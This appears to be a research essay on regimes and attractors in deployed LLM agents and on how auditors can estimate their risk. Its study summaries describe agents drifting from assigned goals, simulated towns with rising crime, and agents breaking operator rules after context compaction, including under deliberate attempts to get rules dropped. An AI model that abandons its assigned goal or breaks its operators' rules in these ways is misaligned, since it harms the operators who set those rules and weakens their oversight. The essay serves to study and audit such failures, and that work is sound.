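*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) reports the clearest case of one update rule leading to different regimes. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Qian published the predictions and pass marks before the runs, and the experiment cost $138.76.

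In the first part, agents with different information bet against one another on a hidden outcome. In theory, a better-informed agent's wealth should grow faster than another's by exactly the difference in their information. The largest error was 0.046 nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats), within the limit of 0.05 that Qian had set. The other main predictions about the market also held.

A secondary prediction was that two agents with identical information would end up equally rich. It failed, holding in only two of the four runs that could be scored. The agents tended to bet everything they had, so a single guess on which the two differed could bankrupt one of them, and chance decided which. Bankruptcy is an absorbing state here because an agent with nothing to bet cannot win anything back.

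In the second part, 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. Position 0 represented aligned behavior and carried a control bonus, γ. A competing reward was highest at position 12, where it was 12g. Agents also received a small bonus for choosing the same position as others. Qian tried three values of γ and three of g, with eight runs of 18 rounds for each combination, for a total of 72 runs.

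The population's average distance from position 0 was predicted to be proportional to Vg/γ, where V is the variance of the agents' positions. This law assumes the agents stay spread out, and Qian had required V to be at least 5.31. V never rose above 4.85 because the agents bunched together in every run. Qian's verdict was therefore "domain not found", meaning the law was neither confirmed nor refuted. The table shows the average position in each condition.

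| Control bonus at position 0 | Reward at position 12 is 3 | Reward at position 12 is 8.4 | Reward at position 12 is 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

When the control bonus was larger than the highest competing reward, all 20 agents were at position 0 in every measured round of all eight runs. Otherwise, they mostly gathered near position 12.

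The averages of 10.2 and 10.6 are misleading because they combine two very different outcomes. With a control bonus of 6 and a highest competing reward of 8.4, seven of the eight runs ended between 10 and 14.6, and the other ended at 0.3. The runs differed only in their random seed, and Qian suggests that chance early in a run can decide the outcome.

Basin analysis is meant to detect this, but eight runs are too few to measure it. One of the eight runs reached the aligned outcome, which gives an estimate of 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 53%. The runs were also short, so a longer one might have switched from one outcome to the other.

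Qian also tried small changes to the payouts in this condition. Raising the control bonus by 0.5 did not improve alignment. Lowering g by 0.5, which cut the highest competing reward from 8.4 to 2.4, put every agent at position 0 in all eight runs. Qian labels this comparison exploratory. If the result holds more widely, small increases in oversight may have no effect until they cross a threshold, and may then change the behavior of all the agents at once.

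This result may not hold widely. The agents could see the payout table, so it is hardly surprising that they gathered around the position with the highest payout, and few deployed agents have their incentives laid out so clearly. In an earlier version with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the agents didn't respond to the payouts and stayed scattered.

### Five simulated towns

The longest of these experiments is the 15-day Emergence World study, which Akkil and colleagues ran at Emergence AI. Each of its five towns had ten agents, which kept their own memories, voted on rules, and had to maintain their energy to survive.

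| Model in the town | Survivors | Crimes | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favor |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rapid rise until everyone was dead, within four days | A few proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Steady rise for all 15 days | A moderate amount of voting |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very few | No votes |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Rapid rise, then a plateau | The most participation, with frequent disagreement |

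An empty town is a true attractor if states are grouped by population. New agents can join only if residents pass a proposal at the town hall, so a town with no residents stays empty. The software's rules guarantee this, just as they guarantee that the disabled tool stays disabled because no code re-enables it.

The other outcomes are at most regimes. The Gemini town kept all ten agents and a steady crime rate, so an auditor who counted only survivors would have rated it as highly as the Claude town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the plateau in crime in the mixed town might reflect growing restraint, but it might also just reflect the fact that seven of the ten agents had died by the end.

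The mixed town also produced something like the false-note trap. The town hall marked a proposal to create a new agent as implemented, but the agent never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival, and two of them published a letter of welcome.

Only the model varied between towns, so the experiment compares five update rules. To measure the basins of one rule, the researchers would have to start a single town, such as the Gemini one, many times with different memories, resources and relationships.

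The researchers ran each town several times from the same start. The numbers varied, but each town's overall outcome was consistent, so chance alone probably didn't decide it. However, the paper gives detailed results for only one representative run per town. The researchers also found that agents in the mixed town behaved differently from agents running the same model in a town of their own, which fits the unequal pull that Ko and Geiping measured.

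### Inheriting another agent's history

*Inherited Goal Drift* varies the starting state. An agent told to maximize profit manages investments in a simulated stock market, while other people send it messages pressing it to favor companies with low emissions. The drift score is 0 when all the money is in stocks that serve the assigned goal and 1 when all of it is in stocks that work against that goal. Each condition had ten runs.

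From a clean start, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at almost zero drift for 30 steps. Each of the other models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps and continued it for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure from a clean start, generally kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximizing profit. For Qwen and Gemini, the same update rule led to different behavior depending on the history, which is consistent with two basins.

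Ten steps are too few to distinguish a lasting regime from a slow recovery. In another experiment, the agent had to minimize emissions for the first 32 steps and then pursue profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first 42 steps before a newer model took over. Most of the newer models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old environmental ones. If every step brings the same amount of money and all the money from the first 42 steps is in environmental stocks, then after ten steps of buying only profitable stocks, 42/52 of the portfolio, or 81%, would still be in environmental stocks.

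The paper reasonably counts this as drift, because the instructions required the agent to use its entire budget, including the stocks it already held. But an agent that behaves this way is still moving slowly toward its goal. When the first phase lasted 16 steps instead of 32, drift scores were lower, and the same calculation gives 72%. So at least part of the difference may come from the size of the old portfolio rather than from a stronger pull on the model.

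A third experiment changed the system prompt itself, telling the agent to minimize emissions after 15 steps of maximizing profit. In almost every run, the agent then pursued only one of the two goals. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently stayed with the old goal, while the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. This looks like two attractors, but some agents may not have detected the change.

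The results did not fully carry over to a second environment, a simulated emergency room with five runs per condition, where the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting. Estimating a customer-service agent's basins from how the same model trades stocks would therefore be risky.

### Projected drift

Rath (2026) simulated 847 workflows in *Agent Drift*, with sequences of 5 to 1,847 interactions meant to represent 3 to 18 months of use. Detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. Rath did not measure running agents, so both results are projections that depend on the simulation's assumptions about how agents behave.

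The comparison is also partly circular. Rath defines drift with an index that includes how often agents agree and how often humans have to step in, and then reports that drifting systems have more conflicts and more human interventions. The index might still be useful for monitoring real agents, but the simulation provides no evidence that any of them has a regime, an attractor or a basin.

### Gaps in the evidence

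Apart from the self-conversations, most conditions had ten runs or fewer. With eight runs, there is a 43% chance of missing a regime that occurs one time in ten. Researchers also often average the runs or choose a representative one, which can hide the rare outcome an auditor needs to find. Qian's results would have looked quite different if the paper had given only the average positions.

The runs were also short. Most lasted between 18 and 50 steps, and even Emergence World's 15 days are only a quarter of a two-month deployment. Long runs are expensive. Few of these studies tested whether a settled system returns to its regime after a disturbance. Without longer runs or such tests, a slow transient is easy to mistake for a settled regime.

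There is almost no data from real deployments. Anthropic's 250,000 conversations involved real users, but they were separate conversations from early testing, so they can't be used to track an agent that keeps its memory and works on the same accounts for weeks. Companies that operate such agents could collect much better data by logging many copies over time and recording what each had in memory when its behavior changed.

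## How hard it is to move an agent out of a regime

Few running agents have a regime they can never leave. An agent that avoids a tool because of a false note might retry it when a user asks, and a healthy agent might pick up a false note during an outage. If every state can eventually lead to every other, however improbably, the agent's Markov chain has a single recurrent class. Under the strict definition, the agent then has one attractor that contains every state. That is correct, but an auditor needs to know how long the agent will stay in each regime.

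The *escape rate* of a regime is the probability of leaving it per unit of time. If the rate is constant at r per day, the expected time to escape is 1/r days. At a rate of 0.001 a day, an agent stays for 1,000 days on average, although half of all agents will have left by day 693.

*Incorporating stochastic gene expression, signaling-mediated intercellular interactions, and regulated cell proliferation* (Barkan and Chou, 2025) replaces a living cell's full internal state with a label for its current attractor and a table of the rates at which it jumps between attractors, provided the cell settles quickly and rarely changes attractor. The same simplification should work for an agent that settles within hours and stays for weeks. It fails if the agent takes about as long to settle as it then stays.

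### A chain with two regimes

Suppose an agent has a good regime and a bad one. Each day it moves from good to bad with probability a = 0.001, and from bad to good with probability b = 0.0001. Let p_t be the probability that it is in the bad regime on day t. To be there the next day, it must either be there already and stay, or be in the good regime and cross over:

p_{t+1} = (1 − b)p_t + a(1 − p_t) = a + (1 − a − b)p_t

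The long-run probability p\* is the value that this step leaves unchanged, which is a/(a + b). Subtracting the equation from p\* gives

p\* − p_{t+1} = (1 − a − b)(p\* − p_t)

The gap between the current probability and the long-run one therefore shrinks by the same factor every day. For an agent that starts in the good regime, p_0 = 0 and

p_t = a/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^t]

| Day | Probability of bad regime, starting good | Probability of bad regime, starting bad |
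|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.0% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 5.8% | 99.4% |
| 365 | 30% | 97% |
| Long run | 91% | 91% |

After 30 days, the agent's regime still depends almost entirely on the one it started in, so the two regimes look like attractors with separate basins. In the long run, though, the starting regime makes no difference. A basin stability figure therefore needs a time limit when chance can move the agent between regimes.

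An operator running 1,000 copies would see about one a day enter the bad regime, which might not attract much attention, but about 300 would be in it after a year. Halving the rate of entry would reduce the one-year figure from 30% to 16%. Making the bad regime easier to leave can help more. If the operator instead finds and restarts stuck agents after 100 days on average, b rises to 0.01 and the figure falls to 9%.

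Auditors can estimate the escape rate by dividing the number of escapes by the number of agent-days observed. By the 3/N rule of thumb, showing that the entry rate is below 0.001 per agent-day would take about 3,000 agent-days without an entry, such as 100 copies running for 30 days. Both calculations assume a constant rate, but the rate could easily change as an agent's memory or backlog grows.

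### Pushing a loop out of its regime

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* probably has the most detailed measurements of what it takes to move a language model out of a settled pattern. Pawel Kaplanski ran the paper's 37 experiments on gpt-4o-mini, an older small model from OpenAI. In the main experiments, the model continued a text for 30 steps. The software added each output to the end of the text and kept only the latest 12,000 characters. At step 15, Kaplanski inserted a passage that resembled the loop's own writing. The passage's length, or dose, ranged up to 400 tokens (about 300 words).

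To decide where a run was, Kaplanski turned the last 4,000 characters into an embedding at each step and sorted the embeddings into 12 clusters, which stand in for regimes. The experiments use four measures:

- *Raw switching* is the share of disturbed runs that end in a different cluster from an undisturbed twin, meaning a run from the same starting text.
- The *stochastic floor* is the share of undisturbed twins that end in different clusters from each other.
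- *Net switching* is raw switching minus the stochastic floor.
- *Persistent escape* means that a run changed cluster at the insertion and was still displaced at the end. The looser version requires only that it end outside its original cluster. The stricter version requires it to end in the same cluster that the insertion first pushed it into.

The stochastic floor was 34.7%, meaning that more than a third of the twins ended up in different places by chance alone. An agent with two regimes would have a similar floor if it reached the rarer one 23% of the time from a given start. An auditor who runs each starting state only once can't distinguish such an agent from one whose starting state determines the outcome.

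| Tokens inserted | Raw switching | Net switching | Persistent escape, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 22.8 points | 3.5% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

Raw switching passes 50% at about 40 tokens, or two sentences. Taken alone, that would suggest a very fragile loop. But most of the switching at that dose would have happened anyway, and net switching never exceeded about 32 points. (With a floor of 35%, it could not have exceeded 65.)

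The 40-token figure is also imprecise (95% confidence interval: 8.5 to 242 tokens) because Kaplanski used only five families of starting text and they behaved differently. In a smaller experiment, 400 tokens switched eight of ten runs that began with practical advice but only one of ten that began with emotional topics.

At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at the insertion. Of these, 32 ended in the cluster they had jumped to, 13 went back, and 24 ended somewhere else. The looser version of persistent escape counts both the 32 and the 24, which is 28% of all runs, although the paper states about 36%. By either figure, most runs did not make a lasting move.

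These percentages depend on the clustering method. The stricter figure at 400 tokens was 10% with one alternative method and 39.5% with another. One of these alternatives found only two clusters in this loop, so some of the switches among the 12 clusters may be movements within a single regime.

### The memory rule is part of the system

With the 12,000-character limit, the inserted passage drops out of the model's input after 10 to 15 steps. Kaplanski repeated the experiment with a limit so high that nothing dropped out, and also tested larger doses.

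| Tokens inserted | Changed cluster at the insertion | Ended outside the original cluster | Ended in the cluster first jumped to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 600 | 85% | 69% | 37% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

With the full history, 400 tokens permanently moved about half of the runs out of their original cluster, compared with 28% or 36% under the limit. With 1,500 tokens or more, the share was roughly 75–80%. Only the memory rule had changed. A new memory rule therefore calls for a new audit, like any other change to the harness, even if the operator sees it as a way to save money on tokens.

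The first column of percentages means little at high doses. A passage of 1,500 tokens is about 6,000 characters, so it fills the 4,000-character window that determines the cluster. By the last step, the window contains only what the model has written after the passage, so the other two columns are more informative.

The dip at 2,000 tokens in the last column mostly disappeared when Kaplanski continued the runs to 80 steps, so it may not be a real feature of the loop. At 80 steps, the three highest doses gave 53%, 46% and 46%.

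A short memory limits how long any text, harmful or corrective, can affect an agent. Kaplanski points out that a loop that soon drops a disturbance is also harder to correct once it has drifted. If an operator tells a drifting agent once to return to its task, the agent may comply and then drift again when the message leaves its context window.

In two of the experiments, the loop kept no history. The model rewrote its previous output at each step, and the new version replaced the old one. When Kaplanski replaced an output with the inserted passage, 90–98% of runs ended in a different cluster from their twins. When the model saw the passage for one step but the software did not save it, the figure was 12–32%. The first result mostly shows the effect of replacing the entire state. Agents that periodically replace their history with a summary have a similar weakness, since anything that gets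 into the summary replaces what was there before.

Weaker evidence suggests that some regimes become harder to leave over time. In a simulated dialogue, off-topic text switched 78% of runs to another regime when inserted at step 15, but only 52% when inserted at step 25. However, the later insertion left the runs only a few steps to drift apart, and the text-continuing loop showed no such decline.

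Auditors should not assume that any of these doses apply to a deployed agent, which has tools and a task. Kaplanski confirmed some of the broad patterns on a second small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, but did not remeasure the floor or persistent escape there. Auditors can still use the procedure, but it needs many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from a 35% floor to 50%, an auditor would need about 170 disturbed runs and 170 pairs of undisturbed runs.

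### Losing a rule without a push

An agent can also leave a regime because its harness deletes whatever was keeping it there. Harnesses commonly use *context compaction*, which replaces older parts of the history with a short summary when the context gets too long. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether rules survive compaction. Each test session began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. A long stretch of ordinary work followed, and then a request that would break the rule.

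The test covered seven models and nine tasks. No model broke the rule while it was still in the context, but after a single compaction, they broke it in 30% of sessions. The rate was 47% for agents that had never received the rule. Results ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

Whether agents broke a rule depended almost entirely on whether the summary still contained it. In 405 compacted sessions, some of which included deliberate attempts to get the rule dropped, agents never broke a rule that the summary kept, but broke 38% of the rules it omitted.

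Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. Violation rates were 7–13% across acting models when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, but 33–93% when DeepSeek did. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 53% of sessions when acting on DeepSeek's summaries. Its good record had come from its own summaries, so an audit that tested it with those would not have protected an operator who paired it with a cheaper summarizer.

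Compaction affected company-specific rules most, raising their violation rate by 50 points, compared with 6 points for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. The effect also depended on where the rule appeared. In a test with three models, compaction did not raise the violation rate when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. It raised the rate by 33 to 50 points when the rule was in a user's instruction, a memory entry or a tool's output.

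In the two-regime chain, this is a case where b is zero. Once the rule is gone from the context and every stored note, the agent can't recover it unless someone states it again. In Chen's tests, 88% of rules survived when the summary was limited to 300 words, and 23% survived when the limit was 15. If each compaction independently kept a rule with probability 0.88, about 28% of rules would survive ten compactions. The true figure could be higher, because Chen tested one compaction per session and a rule that has survived once may be more likely to survive again.

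Chen's remedy was to have the software restore the rule after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% in the main tests, though Chen reports that it can still fail under harder conditions. Like the memory that stores some uncertainty about a broken tool, the remedy changes the update rule, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that an agent has gone wrong.

### Steering a network into a chosen attractor

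Biologists have studied how to move a system between attractors deliberately because they want to turn one type of cell into another. In a Boolean network, this means finding a few variables to set so that the network ends in a chosen attractor from any starting state. They can set the variables once, hold them for a while, or hold them permanently.

Su and Pang compared the three on 16 biological networks with between 10 and 321 variables. For nine of the networks, a one-off change had to set at least ten variables at once, and in one case 24. Holding variables temporarily never required more than five. A 35-variable model of bladder cancer required 14 variables for a one-off change and 2 for a temporary hold. Even if the 14 can be identified, changing them all at once in a living cell is very hard.

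A temporary intervention also has to end at the right time. *A Dynamics-based Approach for the Target Control of Boolean Networks* (Su and Pang, 2020) shows that the intervention must last until the network is in the strong basin of the target, from which no other attractor is reachable. In some cases it must also end, because the target attractor doesn't exist while the intervention holds variables fixed. An auditor might find something similar if a supervisor approves every action while an agent recovers. The agent may behave well under supervision, but it can't resume normal operation until the supervision stops, and the auditor can't tell whether it has changed regime until then.

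These methods guarantee the result, but they require the complete update rules and a known target, and they must compute the target's basin. Su and Pang expect their methods to have difficulty with networks of several hundred variables. For two networks of only 52 and 67 variables, the search for temporary interventions covering every attractor did not finish within twelve hours. Nobody has complete update rules for a language model, so an operator has to find a working intervention by trial and error.

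### Getting real agents back

Agents correct many of their own errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that use computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. Three models recovered from between 46% and 66% of their errors on desktop tasks, and GPT-5 recovered from 33% on web tasks. The web logs had no screenshots, which may have hidden some recoveries. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), two other web agents recovered from about 36% and 31% of their departures from a human's path through the task.

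Most of these errors are part of a transient and are not themselves regimes. An "unrecovered" error is one the agent had not fixed when the log ended. Still, a test of any repair needs a comparison group. If an operator restarted every agent at its first error, then by these figures about half of the apparent rescues would have happened without the restart.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*. They run the agent from the same state with and without a recovery step, and count rescues and harms separately. Using the recovery step only where it seemed worthwhile raised success on simulated household tasks slightly, from 70.33% to 73.33%. The separate counts also show that recovery steps can do harm, which average success alone would not have shown.

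Correcting only the agent's context may not be enough to move it out of a regime. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out that changes to the environment remain after the context is revised, and can keep the agent trapped. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, therefore save matching checkpoints of the context and the environment, so the agent can return to an earlier state of both. They report higher success rates than the comparison methods.

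In the biologists' terms, restoring a checkpoint is a one-off change to every saved variable. It works even if nobody knows which variables kept the agent in the bad regime. But it can't take back an email the agent has sent. AgentRewind also lets the agent keep information from the abandoned attempt, and if that information includes "the tool is broken", the agent could go straight back into the bad regime.

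### Hills and valleys

Many biologists picture a developing cell as a ball rolling through a landscape, an image they owe to Conrad Waddington. Each valley is an attractor, and the height of the ridge around it shows how hard it is to leave. It would be convenient for auditors if they could draw such a map from an agent's logs. The usual formula is

U(x) = −log p(x)

where p(x) is how often the system is near state x in the long run, and U(x) is the height of the landscape there. Places that the system visits often become valleys.

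Biologists disagree about how widely this formula applies. It requires the system's average motion to point straight downhill everywhere and the random jolts to be equally strong everywhere. Critics object that the motion in gene networks partly circulates, which purely downhill motion can't do. Defenders reply that for nearly any system without repeating cycles, a change of coordinates removes the circulation. Barkan and Chou answer that the same change makes the jolts uneven, so it can satisfy one of the two conditions but not both.

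They show that if someone applies the formula anyway, the reconstructed landscape can include false attractors or miss real ones. For example, suppose a system always drifts toward one central point, but the random jolts are much stronger there than anywhere else. The jolts keep knocking it away from the center, and it lingers on either side, where they are weaker. The formula then produces two valleys, with a hill at the only real attractor. An agent could plausibly behave like this, since a language model's output is far more variable in some contexts than in others.

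Kaplanski drew landscapes of this kind from the text embeddings and treats them only as descriptions. Ridge heights typically varied by 14–24% across 45 reasonable settings of the software. Their order was more stable, and undisturbed runs had the highest ridges in 98% of the settings.

Barkan and Chou recommend describing the direction in which the system tends to move from each state. This description still has attractors, but it doesn't require assuming a landscape. For an agent with a few known regimes, the equivalent is a table of the rates at which it jumps between them.

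The two-regime chain shows why the time spent in each regime can't replace that table. In the long run, it spends 91% of its time in the bad regime, but so does a chain with both transition rates a hundred times higher. If both chains start in the good regime, the slow one has a 3% chance of being in the bad regime on day 30, and the fast one has an 88% chance. To tell them apart, an auditor has to count how often agents cross from one regime to the other.

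## Defining basin-weighted risk

An auditor who knows how often agents enter each regime still has to decide how much each regime matters. *Attractor Basins in Concurrent Systems* (2024) gives an example from cells, where some attractors are healthy cell types and others are cancerous. There seems to be no standard measure that weights each regime's harm by its probability, although several come close.

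### The nearest existing measures

*Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch* (2016) estimates the probability that a system reaches the attractor its designers expect. It treats the probability of reaching any other attractor as the risk of failure, and counts every failure equally. In *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020), Wunderling, Gelbrecht and colleagues measured basins in a model of five parts of the climate system, including two ice sheets and the Amazon rainforest. They call a state in which four or five parts have tipped "highly undesired", but they don't quantify the damage.

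Bien, Schultz and colleagues (2021), in *Resilience basins of complex systems*, start from a distribution of adverse influences and compute the probability that the system responds well enough. This method suits agents because an influence can be a lasting change in the system's surroundings, such as the arrival of a new group of users. But each response either passes or fails, so an agent that leaks one address would count the same as one that leaks the whole customer database.

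Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, start from the harm instead. They adapt the formula banks use to estimate the expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default, the amount at stake, and the share of that amount the bank would lose. Their version for an AI agent multiplies the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", meaning how many accounts, records or systems the action can reach. This formula measures harm without distinguishing between regimes.

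### The simple form

Suppose an agent can settle into m regimes. If p_k is the probability of ending in regime k and h_k is the average harm per day there, the simplest basin-weighted risk is

R = p_1 h_1 + p_2 h_2 + … + p_m h_m

For a finite Markov chain, R is the long-run average cost. Let c(i) be the harm of a day in state i. Once the chain enters recurrent class k, it spends a fixed long-run share π_k(i) of its time in each state i of that class, so its average daily harm is

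h_k = Σ π_k(i) c(i)

The harm done in a run before it enters a class is finite, so that harm's contribution to the daily average shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer. Each run's average therefore converges to h_k, the long-run average daily harm in the class k it enters. Averaging these limits over runs, with p_k as the probability of entering class k, gives R. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states both steps and notes that the underlying results also hold for chains that cycle.

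The invented agent has such a cycle under synchronous updating. If each step with a backlog counts as 1 and every other step as 0, h is 0 for state 000, 1 for state 111, and 1/2 for the cycle. With all eight starting states equally likely, R = 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.

When harm is not proportional to time, an auditor should calculate the harm of each regime first and average afterwards. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) shows that the expected loss of a single run can then differ from the loss of the average run, however long the run is. Suppose half of all agents get stuck permanently and the rest never do, and harm is the square of the share of time an agent spends stuck. The average share is 1/2, and squaring it gives 1/4. But each agent's harm is either 1 or 0, so the average harm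 is 1/2.

### An example with three regimes

The figures below are invented. A unit of harm might be an hour of staff time spent putting things right.

| Regime | Probability | Harm per day | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| Wasteful | 0.095 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Destructive | 0.005 | 200 | 1.000 |
| Total | 1 | | 1.185 |

The rarest regime contributes 84% of the risk. It would appear 1.5 times on average in an audit of 300 independent runs, and the risk estimate depends almost entirely on how often it happens to appear.

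| Runs that end in the destructive regime | Probability | Typical estimate of R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 34% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 3 or more | 19% | 2.2 or more |

More than one audit in five would miss the regime and report a sixth of the true risk. The usual standard error would not reveal the problem, because it depends on the spread among such an audit's runs, and none of them did serious harm. The 95% confidence interval would be only about 0.19 ± 0.03.

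By the 3/N rule of thumb, seeing no destructive run in 300 shows only that the destructive regime's probability is below about 1%. Because that regime causes 200 units of harm a day, it could still add up to 2 units a day to the expected harm, more than ten times the estimate. Showing that it adds less than 0.1 units a day would take about 6,000 runs with none destructive.

Ordinary benchmark scores have a similar weakness. *MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026), which tests agents that keep memories across sessions, notes that a model with 78% average accuracy may still leak data in 4% of episodes. It also warns that shortening a benchmark to save money tends to remove the rare, severe cases first.

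### Where the runs start

The probabilities in R depend on the reference distribution. For example, if the random-update version of the invented agent causes one unit of harm per day in 111 and none in 000, R is 0.5 when all eight starting states are equally likely. R is 0 when every agent starts in 000 and nothing disturbs it, and 0.6 for the earlier mix of disturbances that left 80% of agents in 100 and 20% in 110.

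Basin-weighted risk reflects the risk an operator faces only if the distribution of starting states comes from deployment and includes outages and other disturbances at their real frequencies. Auditors can still use unusual starting states to find regimes, provided they correct for the oversampling when they estimate risk.

For example, suppose 2% of deployments have an outage, and the destructive regime follows a quarter of outages and never arises otherwise. Its overall probability is then the same 0.005. If the auditor causes an outage in 150 of the 300 runs, about 37 of them will end in the destructive regime instead of one or two. Multiplying the share of outage runs that end there by 0.02 then gives a much more precise estimate of the probability. This works only if the auditor already suspected outages.

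### Harm before settling and after leaving

R is a long-run average, so harm during the transient does not affect it. An agent that deletes a database on its second day and behaves perfectly afterwards has an R of zero. *Markov Rewards Processes with Impulse Rewards and Absorbing States* (2021) describes a way to count such harm by attaching a cost to each transition and adding up the costs until the chain reaches an absorbing state. If Q is the matrix of transition probabilities between unsettled states, and g lists the expected harm of the next step from each of those states, the expected total harm before settling is (I − Q)⁻¹g.

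The undecided agent with random updates stays undecided with probability 1/3 at each step, so it spends 1.5 steps undecided on average. If it does 2 units of harm in each of those steps, the total harm before it settles averages 3 units.

The simple form also assumes that an agent never leaves the regime it settles in. In the two-regime chain of the previous section, agents cross over in both directions. Suppose an operator runs such an agent for 60 days from the good regime. The number of days in the bad regime can be estimated in several ways:

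| Basis of the estimate | Days in the bad regime, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| The regime it starts in | 0 |
| Its probability of being in the bad regime on day 60 | 3.5 |
| The long-run share of time in the bad regime | 55 |
| The day-by-day probabilities, added up | 1.7 |

Only the last figure is right. The repair is to replace "the probability of ending there" with the expected number of days spent there.

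### How long the agent runs

Basin-weighted risk must be defined over a stated time horizon, such as the length of the deployment. Without one, harm can become certain even if the chance of it at each step is small, as in SafetyDrift's chain.

Nagaraj and Lee build a horizon into their formula. If each step has probability h of a harmful action, the probability of at least one in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. For h = 0.004, this is 4.7% in 12 steps and 9.2% in 24. (They describe the growth as faster than proportional when h is small, but by their own formula, doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the probability.)

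### Harm that cannot be undone

A daily rate can describe the harm from a growing backlog but not from a leaked password, which does its damage once. Suppose the destructive regime does 12,000 units of harm on the first day and none afterwards. Over 60 days, this is the same total as 200 units a day. But if the operator stops the agent on the second day, that prevents about 11,600 units of harm in the daily case and none in the one-off case. The auditor should therefore attach one-off harm to the transition that causes it, and report it separately from harm that stops when the agent stops.

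Nagaraj and Lee also limit the probability of an irreversible catastrophe, and no improvement elsewhere can make up for exceeding that limit. The limit has to suit the scale of the deployment. In their simulation, human review reduced the probability to about 0.00066 per session, within the limit of 0.001. At a million sessions a year, that would still mean about 660 catastrophes a year.

Nagaraj and Lee then prove that only prevention, meaning the agent cannot take the action at all, can make such a risk acceptable. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That assumption holds for an action that takes effect before anyone can look at it, but not for deleting a database when a human must approve the deletion first. Review also reduced the number of catastrophes in their own simulation.

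### Regimes nobody has seen

The 3/N rule limits the probability of a single regime that the auditor describes in advance, not the combined probability of all unseen regimes. If there were 1,000 regimes, each with a probability of 0.1%, 300 runs could show at most 300 of them. The other 700 or more would have a combined probability of at least 70%.

Auditors can avoid this problem if they define the outcome by its harm before the audit. For example, they could count a run as severe if it does more than 10 units of harm in a day. If none of the 300 runs is severe, the probability of a severe run is below about 1%, however many regimes could cause one.

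Turning this into a limit on harm also requires a worst case. In the example it was 200 units a day, but an auditor can't know how harmful an unseen regime is. The agent's permissions may cap the harm. If the agent can spend at most 200 units a day and has no other way to do damage, the limit is 2 units a day. If it can spend 10,000, the limit is 100. Halving the agent's spending cap reduces the limit on harm as much as doubling the number of runs, and is usually far easier.

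### Copies that fail together

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies of the example agent. The expected harm is 1,185 units a day whether or not the copies fail independently. If they fail independently, about five will be in the destructive regime, and all 1,000 will almost certainly never be in it at once. If a single update decides the regime of every copy, there is a 0.5% chance that all 1,000 become destructive and do 200,000 units of harm a day.

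Nagaraj and Lee simulated this for groups of 256 agents and estimated how much money per agent would cover the losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. Their estimate was $153 if the agents failed independently and $782 if they shared a model, compared with $2,245 for an agent on its own. The dollar figures are illustrative, and the gap depends on how strongly the simulation links the agents' failures. Nobody has measured that link for deployed agents.

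To account for shared failures, the auditor has to treat the whole group as one system. *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks* extends basin stability to disturbances that hit several units of a network at once. For example, an auditor could take a tool offline for 50 copies at the same time. Shared causes also weaken the 3/N rule, which assumes independent runs. If all 300 runs use the same model version in the same week, they provide little evidence about what a bad update would do.

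### The repaired definition

With these repairs, basin-weighted risk becomes the expected total harm over a stated horizon T from a stated starting distribution μ:

R(T, μ) = E[c(X_0, X_1) + c(X_1, X_2) + … + c(X_{T−1}, X_T)]

Here X_t is the state on day t, X_0 is drawn from μ, and c(i, j) is the harm done on a day that begins in state i and ends in state j. If copies can fail together, X_t is the joint state of all copies. The auditor should report the total along with the probability of irreversible harm and the limit on severe outcomes that never appeared in the tests.

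If agents in the three-regime example settle into a regime immediately and never leave it, the expected total over 60 days is 71 units. An audit that did not find the destructive regime would report 11 units, plus up to 120 units for severe outcomes it might have missed.

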